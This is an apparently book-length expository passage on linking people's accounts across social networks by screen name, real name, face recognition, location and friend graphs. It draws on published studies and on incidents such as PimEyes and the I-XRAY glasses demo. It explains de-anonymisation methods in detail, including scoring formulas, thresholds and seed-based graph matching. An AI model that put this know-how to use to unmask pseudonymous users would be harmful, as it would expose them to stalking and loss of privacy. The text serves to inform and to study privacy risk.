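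### When people change their screen name

Liu and colleagues asked 153 volunteers, mostly students and office workers under 36, how they choose screen names. Of those who used online communities, 87% had more than one screen name. The most common reason, given by 58%, was that somebody else had already taken the name they wanted. Only 22% said they were protecting their privacy. Among people with several screen names, 89% had a main one, usually because it was easier to remember.

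The researchers also examined 75,472 people who had listed their accounts on About.me. These people had an average of 3.9 accounts and 2.4 different screen names, and 47% of pairs of accounts with the same owner had identical screen names. To link the other 53% by screen name, a classifier has to recognise one name as an altered version of the other.

Someone who finds nora_clay taken will often settle for something close to it. In Perito and colleagues' data, the average edit distance was 4.2 between two different screen names of one person and 12 between those of two random people. They extended their formula to use this:

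P(same owner) = P(v | u) ÷ ((W − 1)P(v) + P(v | u))

P(v | u) is the probability that somebody with the screen name u would change it to v. The model estimates this from the edits involved, such as adding a digit at the end. Suppose there are a billion people, and 1% of those who change their screen name add a 7 at the end. If nora_clay7 has a surprisal of 40 bits, there is a 92% probability that it belongs to the same person as nora_clay. If sarah7 has a surprisal of 20 bits, the probability that it belongs to the same person as sarah is only about 0.001%, because about a thousand other people might have chosen sarah7.

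Perito and colleagues tested screen-name matching on 10,000 pairs of names from people who had listed their accounts on their Google profiles, mixed with 10,000 random pairs. For each name, the program picked the most similar other name and declared a match if the score passed a threshold. Its precision stayed high until it had found about 71% of the matching pairs. Beyond that point, a method that gave extra weight to rare fragments of a name did better. Plain Jaro similarity and normalised edit distance also did surprisingly well, perhaps because they favour long strings and long screen names tend to be rare (the correlation between length and surprisal, a measure of how improbable a name is, was 0.80).

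We can't use the 71% to estimate how many people in general could be linked this way, because half the pairs in the test were matches and everyone in the matching pairs had made their accounts public. The researchers also could not get confirmed matches from dating or medical sites, where people have more reason to choose an unrelated name.

In *Connecting Users across Social Media Sites* (2013), Reza Zafarani and Huan Liu built a much more elaborate method, MOBIUS, which estimates whether a screen name belongs to a person, given one or more others they are known to use. It is based on people's habits and limitations when choosing names. People have limited memories, so they reuse names and keep to similar lengths. They know a limited number of words, and they often type on the same keyboard, have favourite numbers and abbreviate in the same way. MOBIUS turns such patterns into 414 features.

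*Making Thin Data Thick* (Zafarani, 2015) reports tests of a method for linking accounts on 100,179 matching examples from 32 sites and as many non-matching ones. The method was right 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the learning algorithm. Looking for identical names was right at most 77% of the time, and Perito and colleagues' likelihood measure was right 78% of the time.

Ten of the 414 features were enough for 92.7% accuracy, and the features describing how people modify and reuse their names reached 93.7% on their own. The features for typing patterns alone reached only 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose from 91% with one of a person's screen names known to nearly 100% with 25 or more, though there was little gain after seven.

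Zafarani made the non-matching examples by pairing screen names at random, so they were easy to reject. He notes that their features were far from those of the matching pairs. This may also be why Perito and colleagues' measure did hardly better in his test than looking for identical names. If strangers in a test almost never have the same name, knowing which names are rare helps little. Rarity made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' test, where every pair had identical screen names, as candidates for a match often will in a real search.

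Screen names also add less when the profile shows a real name. When Quelle and colleagues searched Bluesky for academics, the index of profile names was the only one to find the right account for 24% of the known pairs. The index of screen names was the only one to find it for another 5%, and the index based on meaning for 1%. Before comparing profile names, the researchers removed accents and titles such as "Dr" because these can make one person's names look different.

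### Rare names expose people, common names confuse them

Rarity matters for real names in the same way. If 100 people have a surname and one person in 100 has a particular first name, about one person has both. If two million people have the surname, about 20,000 have both. Someone with the rare full name is easy to link across networks, and their main risk is being linked correctly. People with the common full name are hard to link, but a poorly built classifier may assign them somebody else's account.

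Record linkage methods can partly correct for common names. *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) proposes putting agreement on a very common first name, such as John, in its own category, so that it can carry less weight than agreement on other names. The paper points out that chance agreements on a name grow with the product of the number of people who have it in each database. If two databases each have 100 people called John, there are 10,000 pairs of Johns, and at most 100 of them are correct.

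People with rare screen names may also be easier to link because they tend to fill in more of their profiles. In Liu and colleagues' forum data, accounts with rarer screen names were more likely to show a picture, a location or a signature. The researchers suggest that some people choose a distinctive name because they want others to recognise them, and keep the rest of their profile distinctive for the same reason. Accounts with common names are harder to tell apart by name, and they also had more blanks, which left a classifier with less other information to use.

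Rare surnames are not spread evenly across a population. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) uses the US Census Bureau's list of the 156,620 surnames that occurred at least 100 times in the 2020 census. Among about two million voters in North Carolina and Florida, around 12% had a surname that was not on the list, and such surnames were especially frequent in certain minority groups. The study predicted race and did not link accounts. If these surnames are as rare as they appear, people who have them should be easier to find on a second network, though some of the surnames may only be unusual spellings or combinations of common ones.

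For other groups the main problem is false matches. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) linked people with US doctorates to their scientific publications. For names classified as East Asian, only about 6% of the candidates with a matching name were correct. The share was substantially higher for names classified as French or Germanic. The researchers attribute the difference to East Asian names recurring often and having similar structures, and they used the text and citations of the publications to distinguish people with the same name. The 6% figure doesn't apply to social networks, which have different members and attributes, but a classifier that relies on names would face the same difficulty there.

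A single accuracy figure for everyone hides such differences. Researchers can reveal them by calculating errors separately for each group, but a false match may join people from two groups. *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration* (2024) therefore counts a pair as a minority pair if either record belongs to the minority. Otherwise, the minority's error rate could leave out cases where the classifier confused a minority member with someone from the majority.

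### Names that change between languages and over time

String measures also work less well for some naming systems than for others. *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023) gives examples from Chinese. Cai and Tsai are the same surname in two systems for writing Chinese in Latin letters, pinyin and the older Wade–Giles, but their Jaro similarity is 0.72. Zhen and Zheng are different surnames with a similarity of 0.93. A classifier that relied on these scores would tend to treat Cai and Tsai as different surnames and Zhen and Zheng as the same one.

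The study reduced the first problem by converting names that didn't match exactly from pinyin to Wade–Giles and comparing them again. Using the full name also narrowed the matches far more than using the surname alone. When the researchers compared their participants with a commercial database, they found about 140,000 matches on the surname in pinyin and 10,000 on the first name, but only 441 on both.

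Initials can make two versions of the same name look unrelated. *Cross-Language Personal Name Mapping* (2014) compares Egyptian scholars' names in Arabic with their names in Latin letters, where Abdullah Mohamed Aly may appear as "A. M. Aly". The edit distance between Mohamed and M is 6, which is greater than the distance between many unrelated short names. A program has to handle initials separately, or it will count an ordinary abbreviation as strong evidence against a match.

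Converting a name from one alphabet to another can lose information. *Multilingual person name recognition and transliteration* describes an early system that converted Russian and Arabic spellings into Latin letters and looked for the most similar name in a database. It correctly identified 50 of 53 Russian spellings and 25 of 30 Arabic ones, though these samples are too small to show which language is harder. The Russian spelling of Jean-Claude Juncker became "Jan-Klod Yunker", which the system matched with the footballer Carsten Jancker. In Arabic, which usually omits short vowels, "John Garang" became "Jon Qrnq" and matched nobody.

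Language models have since made spelling less of an obstacle. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) combines string measures with models that compare names in their original scripts. Removing the step that converts names to Latin letters lowered F1 by at most about three percentage points, because the language models could compensate when the string measures failed. The system had more trouble telling similar people apart. In almost all of its errors in a test on North Carolina voters, the right person was on the shortlist but ranked below the wrong one. Better handling of scripts helps the system match different spellings of a name, but not determine which of two people with that name owns an account.

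People also change their names, for example when they marry, divorce or transition, and may update one profile before another. Suppose Nora Veldin becomes Nora Tamsin on only one network. The Jaro similarity between her old and new names is 0.76. A stranger called Nora Weldon would score 0.88 against the old name, so a classifier using only names would rank the stranger first. But if Nora keeps the screen name nora_clay on both networks, people may still be able to link her accounts, including someone she hoped would not.

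## What do profile photos and stated locations add?

Photos can link two accounts even when the account names have nothing in common. A program can check whether two profile photos are copies of the same picture or show the same person's face. The face check can link Nora's accounts if she uses a holiday snapshot on one network and a studio portrait on the other. If both profiles show the glazed bowl, only the check for copies can link them, because there is no face to compare.

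### Finding copies of one picture

Social networks resize and compress uploaded photos, so two copies of a picture are rarely identical files. Perceptual hashing reduces each picture to a short fingerprint that mostly survives these changes. In a common version, the program shrinks the picture to a small grey square and separates the broad patterns of light and dark from the fine detail. It keeps 64 numbers that describe the broad patterns, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each one below it. The fingerprints of two copies differ in only a few of the 64 digits, while those of unrelated pictures typically differ in about half.

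SIFT, short for scale-invariant feature transform, finds small, distinctive spots in a picture, such as the rim of Nora's bowl. It describes the light and dark around each spot with a list of numbers that changes little when the picture is resized or rotated. The program then counts how many spots in one picture closely match spots in the other. If Nora crops the picture, some spots disappear but the rest still match. Goga and colleagues used both methods because perceptual hashing works poorly on some resized images and SIFT on computer-generated ones.

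Neither method helped much. A reused photo was good evidence that two accounts belonged to the same person, but people rarely reused one. Even between Twitter and LinkedIn, where reuse was most common, only 31% of people with a photo on both had the same one.

### Recognising one face in different pictures

Face recognition can link two accounts with different photos if both photos show the owner's face. A detector first finds the face in each photo, and the program usually rotates and crops the image to put the eyes in a standard position. A neural network then converts the face into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photos of people whose identities they know, adjusting it until photos give similar lists only when they show the same person. The network learns to rely less on lighting, angle and hairstyle, and more on features that stay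 the same from photo to photo.

To compare two embeddings, a and b, many programs use cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose embeddings had three numbers, and Nora's snapshot had the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and her portrait (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their similarity would be 0.96. A stranger's photo with the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.48 to the snapshot.

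The last step is to apply a threshold, which developers set by measuring how often pairs of different people pass it. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of methods for disguising faces, did this with three million such pairs and a score that combined several recognisers. One pair in 100 passed at a threshold of 0.172, one in 1,000 at 0.247, and one in 10,000 at 0.316. These values don't carry over to other systems. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of errors in face-recognition tests, notes that a threshold doesn't even transfer to a different way of cropping the face.

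### More faces, more lookalikes

Researchers call the set of faces that a program searches the gallery. It plays the same part as the candidate set in profile matching, and its size matters just as much:

expected false matches = number of strangers in the gallery × false-match rate

If face matching wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, a search through a million strangers returns about 100 lookalikes. A stricter threshold that accepts one stranger in a million would cut this to about one, but would also miss more true matches.

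In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the best lookalike resembles the person being sought. They took police photos of eight men and searched for each man in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, after removing his own pictures. The average similarity of the best lookalike was 0.18 in the smallest gallery, 0.25 in the middle one and 0.41 in the largest. The last increase is suspiciously large for a gallery only five times bigger, and may be partly because the largest gallery came from a later version of the dataset. But the upward trend fits earlier studies they cite, in which larger galleries raised strangers' similarity scores and left those of true matches almost unchanged.

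Lookalikes also fooled people in the same study. After memorising the men's faces, 104 students looked for them in line-ups of six photos. When a lookalike from the gallery of 500 replaced the man, 8% picked the lookalike, compared with 20% when the lookalike came from the gallery of 24,000. Somebody checking two profiles can compare the photos side by side, which the students could not. But having a person confirm the program's best match is still a weak safeguard, because the program has already selected the stranger who is hardest to tell from the right person.

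### From a pseudonym or a passer-by to a Facebook profile

Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014) showed in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* that commercially available face recognition software could identify people who used pseudonyms. They first presented the work in 2011.

For their first experiment, they took the 5,818 profiles from one North American city on a popular dating site whose members used pseudonyms. Without logging in to Facebook, they then used a search engine to collect 277,978 Facebook profiles of people who probably lived in that city. The software, PittPatt, found about 111,000 faces in the Facebook photos and at least one face in 85% of the dating profiles. It made more than 500 million comparisons between the two sets of faces in about 15 hours.

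The researchers could not check their matches against real names because the dating site's members hid theirs. For each dating profile, they took the Facebook face with the highest score and had at least five people judge whether the two photos showed the same person. At least two thirds of the judges thought so for 369 profiles (6.3%), and more than half did for 610 (10.5%). The researchers concluded that about one member in ten was identifiable.

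That figure could be too high, because judges may accept a lookalike, and these judges agreed only moderately with one another. It could also understate the risk, because the researchers had one Facebook photo per person and considered only the top result, and some of the dating site's members had no Facebook account in the collection.

The second experiment recruited 93 passers-by in the foyer of a college building. Each volunteer had three webcam pictures taken and then filled in a survey. Meanwhile, software compared their faces with about 353,000 faces from photos on profiles in the college's Facebook network, which took about three seconds per person. Three judges looked at the ten best results for each volunteer, and for 31% of the volunteers they all agreed that one of the photos showed that person. The software found one man in a picture that a friend had uploaded, although he had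 predicted that his privacy settings would keep him from being found.

In a follow-up on how much a single link could reveal, the researchers invited the 29 volunteers they had identified and found public details for, and 18 replied. The researchers had guessed five interests for each from the linked profiles, and on average almost four were right. For five of the 18, they also predicted the first five digits of the person's US Social Security number within four attempts.

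The searches were limited to one city and one college. The researchers point out that a wider search would produce more false matches, so the results don't show that they could have identified one dating profile in ten, or one passer-by in three, by searching all of Facebook.

### How accurate is face recognition now?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face-recognition software. In 2010 the best program it tested found the right person in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots 93% of the time, according to Communications of the ACM. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that by 2023 a program from Idemia, a French biometrics company, was right 99.88% of the time in a gallery of 12 million. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) again reports first place with 12 million mugshots in NIST's results of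 August 2026. The company also says that on a harder task, matching visa photos with pictures taken at the border, it has cut its errors by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

Face search has also become faster. ROC, an American vendor, says its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds in a NIST test. That is roughly 900 times as many comparisons per second as in the dating-site experiment, though on different hardware.

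The 99.88% rate for mugshots may not hold for profile photos. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and reports that accuracy declines with webcam pictures and "wild" images. In a 2013 NIST test, searches failed about three times as often with poorly controlled webcam pictures as with higher-quality photos. Accuracy is therefore likely to be higher for a LinkedIn portrait, which is often close to a passport photo, than for a party picture with sunglasses.

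Scores on public research datasets need even more caution, because the same people may appear in the training and test data. According to *Contamination at the Operating Point*, this inflates accuracy at strict thresholds by an order of magnitude. The study used an automatic audit to find the overlaps, and one person checked a sample of them. Between 51% and 80% of the sampled overlaps were real, depending on how unclear cases are counted, so the exact extent of the overlap is uncertain. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) reduces the problem by testing commercial services only on photos published online in the previous 12 months, which the companies are less likely to have trained on.

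### Public face search and smart glasses

Acquisti and colleagues had to build their own gallery. Several websites now do this for their users, who upload a photo and get back web pages that show similar faces. In 2022 the *New York Times* tested one such site, PimEyes, on its own journalists. The results included a decade-old picture from an art museum, a crowd at a music festival and a stranger's snapshot from a Greek airport with one of the reporters in the background, according to InsideHook's *You Can Now Search Faces on the Internet With Disturbing Accuracy*. In most of its mistakes, PimEyes matched women on the staff with people on pornographic sites.

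PimEyes says it doesn't collect pictures from social networks, which would limit its use for linking accounts. But *Face Recognition for the Masses* reports that pictures from Instagram, Twitter and YouTube have turned up in its results.

These engines have had far less scrutiny than the vendors' software that NIST tests. The newspaper's test shows that PimEyes can find obscure pictures, but it involved only a handful of reporters, too few to give an error rate. In *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, Silverman (2025) asked nine services how they handle data and who owns them, and some wouldn't name their owners. Stronger claims have been made without a published test to support them. For example, a letter to PimEyes from US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) cites an activist's claim that the engine can identify a masked person if 35% of the face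 is visible.

In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated such a search connected to a camera. Their project, I-XRAY, combined Meta's camera glasses with PimEyes, a language model and public databases. It went from a stranger's face to a name, then to a phone number and home address, as 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes. WBUR (2025) spoke to a man whom one of the students had approached at a Boston-area station, apparently recognising him from his work. A month later he learned from the students' viral video how the student had really known who he was. The students did not release the software, and they published advice on getting out of the databases it used, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab. A demonstration video shows successes, so it isn't evidence of how often the system named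 nobody or the wrong person.

Meta itself has since built parts of a similar feature. In June 2026 *WIRED* found face-recognition code, called NameTag internally, in the glasses' companion app. The feature did not appear to be switched on, Horne (2026) writes in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. The code would turn a face into a numerical signature and compare it with profiles stored on the wearer's phone, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). That collection could be much smaller than the web, so it would contain fewer lookalikes but also let the wearer identify fewer strangers. Meta called the feature exploratory and removed the code a day after the report.

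### Turning a place name into a score

A stated location is much weaker evidence than a face, but it's useful for deciding which faces to compare. Acquisti and colleagues used it to limit their gallery to one city.

"Leeds", "Leeds, UK" and "West Yorkshire" may all describe Nora's home, but a string measure would treat the last as different. Goga and colleagues therefore sent each text to an online map service, which returned a latitude and longitude, and used the distance between the two points as the score, so lower is better. Leeds and the neighbouring city of Bradford are about 14 km apart, so two profiles that name them would still count as close. However, the distance can be wrong by more than 6,000 km if the service returns the coordinates of Leeds, Alabama, instead.

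A stated city can separate people who share a name, though it can't identify anyone by itself. Leeds has about 800,000 inhabitants, so among a billion people, living there carries about 10 bits of surprisal, and picking out one person takes around 30. When Goga and colleagues lowered the threshold of their improved SVM until false matches far outnumbered true ones, all the false matches had similar real names and 89% had similar screen names. Only 1% had similar locations, compared with 41% of the true matches. Among pairs like these, an agreeing location has a likelihood ratio of about 40, nearly as high as that of an agreeing year of birth in the record-linkage example.

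A disagreement tells us much less. Most of the true matches had no agreeing location either.

### Three hundred people called Anna Holt

Suppose a program is looking for the second account of Anna Holt, an invented woman who lives in Leeds and whose profile photo on the first network shows her face. The second network has a million accounts, and 300 of them, including hers, belong to people named Anna Holt. Of these 300, 180 show no location, 116 give another place and four give Leeds.

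The program compares Anna's face with the photos on the four Leeds accounts. The similarities are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.07, and the fourth photo shows a cat. With a threshold of 0.25, only the account at 0.68 passes.

The face alone would not have been enough. Suppose the threshold lets through one stranger in 1,000, and every account shows a face:

| Accounts compared | Strangers among them | Strangers expected to pass |
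|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 999,999 | 1,000 |
| Everyone called Anna Holt | 299 | 0.3 |
| Anna Holts in Leeds or with no location | 183 | 0.18 |
| Anna Holts in Leeds | 3 | 0.003 |

The name rules out most of the wrong accounts here, and the city removes most of the remaining risk of a wrong match. But the strictest filter is also the most likely to discard Anna's account. If she left her location blank on the second network, her account is among the 180 that the program discarded, and it would be better to keep accounts with no stated location. If the account with the cat photo is hers, the program can't recognise her face and may choose a lookalike's account instead.

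### When a photo shows nobody, or somebody else

Face recognition software fails to find a face in many profile photos. PittPatt found one in only 38% of the Facebook photos from the city and 43% of the main photos in the college network. Yet 83% of the volunteers on campus said that their main photo showed themselves. Volunteers may differ from the rest of the college, but the gap suggests that the software also missed many faces. If so, better detectors will have made it possible to identify more people from the same photos.

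Hiding the face doesn't always prevent recognition. *MIRAGE* (2026), a proposal for protecting bystanders from smart glasses, points out that programs can also recognise people by their clothing, build, posture or, in video, their walk. Clothing might link two profile photos taken on the same day, but is unlikely to link photos taken years apart.

Picture matching can link two accounts that use the same cartoon or stock picture, even though the picture doesn't show the owner's face. The match is fair evidence if the picture is a drawing that Nora made herself, but hardly any evidence if it is a film character that thousands of people use. Perceptual hashing gives both matches the same score, so a classifier also needs a measure of how common the picture is, just as it does for a screen name.

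A portrait that an image generator invented from scratch doesn't show a real person, so face recognition can't use it to identify the account's owner, though it may return someone who looks similar. Using the same invented portrait on two networks still links the accounts as surely as using the same photo. A portrait generated from the owner's photos is riskier, because it may keep enough of the face to match.

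A copied photo causes the opposite problem by giving the wrong account an almost perfect score. When Goga and colleagues set their improved SVM to 95% precision, 14% of its true matches had the same photo on both networks, compared with 57% of its false matches. The published shares for the false matches are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, four with the same photo. Those four may be fakes that copied someone's name and picture, or second accounts of the same person, which the ground truth would have counted as wrong.

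Error rates also differ between groups of people. According to the Lucy Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, face-recognition models are less accurate for races under-represented in their training data. Argueta and colleagues also note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women, because a person's lookalikes mostly come from their own demographic group.

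This makes the table for Anna Holt too optimistic. People with the same name are usually of the same sex and often of similar ethnic background, so they resemble one another more than random strangers do. If one in 100 of the other Anna Holts passed the threshold, rather than one in 1,000, a search of all 300 accounts would return about three wrong accounts along with the right one.

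## Why are friend lists so revealing?

A list of friends can separate people whom a classifier would confuse by name, city or face. Three hundred people may be called Anna Holt, and a few of them may look alike, but they will have different friends. Someone with data on enough of the surrounding network can also use friendships to identify accounts that show no name.

### Counting common friends

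The simplest method is to count the friends whose real name or screen name appears in both lists, as Goga and colleagues did. Names work better here than in a search of the whole network, because a name shared by hundreds of Facebook users will rarely appear in two short lists by chance. The researchers also tried dividing the count by the total number of friends, but this didn't particularly improve the results.

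Two strangers' friend lists can still share a few names by chance. Suppose that Anna and a stranger have 150 friends each, and that the probability of two random people having the same name is 1 in 100,000. Their lists form 150 × 150 = 22,500 pairs of friends, so we would expect 0.225 matches on average. The probability of at least two matches is about 2%, and the probability of at least four is about 0.01%. Of the 299 other Anna Holts, we would therefore expect six or seven to share at least two friends' names with her, but probably none to share four.

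This calculation treats friends as a random sample of the population, but they come from the same few schools, workplaces and families, so Anna's colleagues and relatives may share dozens of friends with her. Few other people share both her name and many of her friends, however, so the two attributes work well together. The hard cases are people such as a father and son with the same name.

Goga and colleagues' classifier depended heavily on common friends. In a realistic test at 95% precision, the improved SVM found 19% of the matching pairs. Of the pairs it found, 91% had at least two friends in common, compared with 17% of those it missed. These figures imply that it found more than half of such pairs, but only about one in 40 of the others. At the much lower threshold where false matches far outnumbered true ones, 68% of the true matches had common friends and practically none of the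 false ones did.

The researchers also tested the classifier without any friend data. Recall fell to 11%, even though they had lowered the required precision to 90%, which allowed twice the share of wrong matches.

Labitzke, Taranu and Hartenstein (2011), in *What Your Friends Tell Others About You*, tested whether counting shared friends is enough to link two profiles with the same name. Their software combined popular German first names and surnames, searched for each combination on two networks at a time, and compared the friend lists of the people it found. It compared more than seven million pairs of profiles from Facebook, MySpace, Xing and StudiVZ.

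When the best candidate shared more than three friends' names with the original profile, no other candidate shared as many, and the runner-up usually shared almost none. At three or fewer, candidates sometimes tied. The researchers therefore treated four shared names as enough for a match.

The researchers could not calculate an error rate, because German data protection law kept them from contacting the account owners. Instead, they compared other details for about 300 pairs of accounts with at least four names in common. Almost all the pairs matched on at least one further detail, and no pair had conflicting details. More than half had the same profile photo, compared with at most 31% for any two networks in Goga and colleagues' data. The people behind these accounts may therefore be unusually consistent, and the rule might work less well for others.

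### Matching accounts by the shape of the network

Counting friends in this way still requires names. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) showed that once a few accounts are known, the pattern of connections alone can be enough to recognise thousands more. The paper used friend graphs, which record every account in a network and the links between them. At the time, companies were sharing such graphs with advertisers and researchers after removing the names, which many assumed made the data anonymous.

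The attack compares an anonymous graph with a graph from another network where the accounts have names. The attack starts from seeds, a few people the attacker has already recognised in both graphs, for example by their screen names. It uses the seeds to recognise some of their friends, then those friends to recognise others.

In an invented example, Nora, Amir, Beth, Carl, Dina and Ewan belong to both networks. The anonymous network shows only account numbers, but the attacker knows that Amir has account 1 and Beth has account 2. On the named network, Nora is friends with both of them. The algorithm looks for an anonymous account that is friends with accounts 1 and 2, and calculates

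score = number of Nora's known friends linked to the account ÷ √(the account's total number of friends)

The totals include friends outside this group of six.

| Anonymous account | Linked to Amir or Beth | Total friends | Score for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account 3 | Both | 4 | 2 ÷ √4 = 1.00 |
| Account 4 | Both | 25 | 2 ÷ √25 = 0.40 |
| Account 5 | Neither | 9 | 0.00 |
| Account 6 | Amir only | 9 | 1 ÷ √9 = 0.33 |

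Accounts 3 and 4 both have links to Amir and Beth. But account 4 has many friends, so it would share a few with almost anyone. Dividing each account's number of shared friends by the square root of its total number of friends corrects for this and ranks account 3 higher.

The algorithm then checks whether the best score stands out from the rest:

eccentricity = (highest score − second-highest score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

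Here the standard deviation is 0.36, so the eccentricity is (1.00 − 0.40) ÷ 0.36, or about 1.7. If the attacker requires an eccentricity of at least 1, account 3 passes. If accounts 3 and 4 had scored the same, the eccentricity would have been zero and the algorithm would have left Nora unmatched. A higher requirement leads to fewer matches, but a larger share of them are correct.

As a last check, the algorithm runs the comparison in reverse, looking for account 3's best match on the named network. Suppose Nora again scores 1.00, while Carl scores 0.33, Dina 0.25 and Ewan 0. The search leads back to Nora, so the algorithm accepts the match. It would have rejected the match if Dina had scored highest.

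The algorithm can now use Nora to identify other people. Ewan is her friend but doesn't know Amir or Beth, so the algorithm couldn't match him from the seeds alone. If account 5 is the only unmatched account linked to account 3, it becomes the best match for Ewan.

On Twitter and Flickr, people can follow someone who doesn't follow them back. The algorithm therefore calculates one score from incoming links and another from outgoing links, then adds them. It also rechecks people it has already matched, because early matches are based on few known friends and are more often wrong.

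### Recognising Flickr users on Twitter

Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the algorithm on 224,000 Twitter accounts and 3.3 million Flickr accounts collected in 2007 and early 2008. They kept the names on Flickr and treated the Twitter graph as anonymous. For ground truth, they found about 27,000 pairs of accounts with exactly the same real name or screen name, and rejected pairs where the match looked like a coincidence. A check of a random sample suggested that well under 5% of the pairs were wrong. They picked 150 pairs as seeds, all with at least 80 connections on Flickr.

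The algorithm identified 30.8% of the known pairs correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and made no match for the other 57%. The abstract describes this as a 12% error rate, but that is a share of all the known pairs. Among the matches that the algorithm did make, precision was

30.8 ÷ (30.8 + 12.1) = 72%

For these percentages, the researchers weighted each pair of accounts by its number of connections, so someone with 200 connections counted as much as ten people with 20. They did this because many accounts are almost inactive and no method could recognise them from their links. The weighting makes sense for measuring the algorithm, but the share of people identified was probably lower than 30.8%, since well-connected people are easier to recognise.

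The way the researchers found the known pairs also limits the result, because everyone in the test had the same real name or screen name on both networks. A simple name search might have linked many of them anyway. The attack poses a greater added risk to people with unrelated names, but the test did not directly measure how well it works on them. The researchers suggest that people with distinctive screen names may be habitual early adopters, for whom the algorithm could work better. The 72% also excludes any matches made for people with an account on only one of the networks, all of which would be wrong.

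Still, the attack worked even though less than 15% of the relationships among people on both networks were the same. The average Twitter account in the data had 38 connections, so if 15% carried over, five or six would remain. As with the count of common friends, that can be enough to distinguish someone from a stranger. La Cava and colleagues found that about 30% of links carried over among people who moved from Twitter to Mastodon. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but graph matching could well be easier when people have left one network for the other.

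In 41% of the wrong matches, the algorithm chose an account directly connected to the correct one. In 55%, the person it chose reported living in the same US state as the right person or, outside the US, the same country. An attacker could therefore use a wrong match to learn something about where someone lives or who they know, or find the right account by looking through the wrong one's connections.

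### Why the number of seeds matters so much

The attack needs enough seeds to spread. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this on pairs of overlapping graphs, each with more than 100,000 accounts, taken from one real social network. The attack either failed to spread and identified at most a few dozen people, or spread and identified a large share of the accounts, which was nearly the same however many seeds it had started with. Almost all of the shift from failure to success happened between 15 and 45 seeds.

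Matching accounts through friends resembles an epidemic, which grows only if each case causes more than one new case on average. Suppose the algorithm needs two known friends to match someone. If only a few people are known, doubling their number roughly quadruples the number of people who have two of them as friends. Each match adds another known person, so above a certain number of known people, each round of matches is larger than the last. Below that number, the algorithm runs out of people it can match.

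The range of 15 to 45 applies only to these graphs, where half of the links among people present in both overlapped. The researchers warn that the number depends heavily on the networks and the choice of seeds. But the pattern means partial protection can fail suddenly, because an attacker with too few seeds can keep collecting them, and a few more may expose thousands of people.

Attackers can find seeds without matching names. The researchers also showed, on a LiveJournal graph with 5.3 million accounts, that it was feasible to recognise a group of four mutual friends by how many connections each had and how many each pair had in common. Attackers may also know their own friends' accounts, or pay people for information about theirs.

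### Faster and more elaborate methods

*An efficient reconciliation algorithm for social networks* (Korula and Lattanzi, 2013) simplified the method so that it could handle much larger networks. The algorithm counts the already matched friends two accounts share, and links the accounts if each is the other's best candidate. It begins with the best-connected accounts and halves the required number of connections in each round. This order matters because people with few friends are easy to confuse while few matches are known. Without this ordering, wrong matches rose by half in one Facebook test.

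They tested the method on a Facebook graph of 63,731 users. They made two copies of the graph, kept each friendship in each copy with 50% probability, and gave the algorithm the correct matches for about 5% of the users. It then made 36,484 correct matches and 236 wrong ones, so more than 99% of its matches were correct.

In another test, the researchers gave every user an impersonator in both copies and assumed that each of the user's friends had a 50% chance of accepting the impersonator's friend request. They kept 75% of the friendships and used 10% of the users as seeds. The algorithm made 46,955 correct matches and only 114 wrong ones. This supports Goga's view that friends are the hardest attribute to fake, because even an impersonator who befriends half of someone's friends has fewer of them than the real person.

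The precision is high partly because the researchers made both copies from the same network by removing friendships at random. Differences between real networks follow a pattern. Nora's colleagues, for example, may all be on the professional network and her fellow potters on the photo-sharing one. Korula and Lattanzi imitated this by deleting whole communities from an artificial network, and the algorithm still made no mistakes. But when they matched French and German Wikipedia articles by the links between them, 17.5% of the new matches were wrong. They did not test the method on people's accounts on two different social networks.

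Other attacks need no seeds and compare features of the graphs directly, such as how many connections each account has. In *Quantification of De-anonymization Risks in Social Networks*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested existing attacks on Facebook data and found that altering the links made the attacks considerably less effective. They also calculated that an attack could in theory achieve much more than the existing ones did, and concluded that stronger attacks were possible. The failure of an existing attack is therefore weak evidence that a graph is safe to publish.

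Many newer methods compare embeddings, as face recognition does, but here each embedding describes an account's position in the network and can also include profile information. For each account, the program looks for the one in the other network with the most similar embedding. *NAEx* (2025), which presents a method for explaining such matches, says that practical systems often keep a pair only if each account is the other's closest match. Narayanan and Shmatikov used the same reverse check. A model usually works only for the networks it was trained on, so an attacker has to retrain it for each new pair of networks.

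*PLANETALIGN* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collects 14 methods for matching networks and 18 datasets so that researchers can compare the methods under the same conditions. It reports that the most accurate recent methods use optimal transport, which considers all the accounts together and looks for the matching with the least total mismatch between the two networks.

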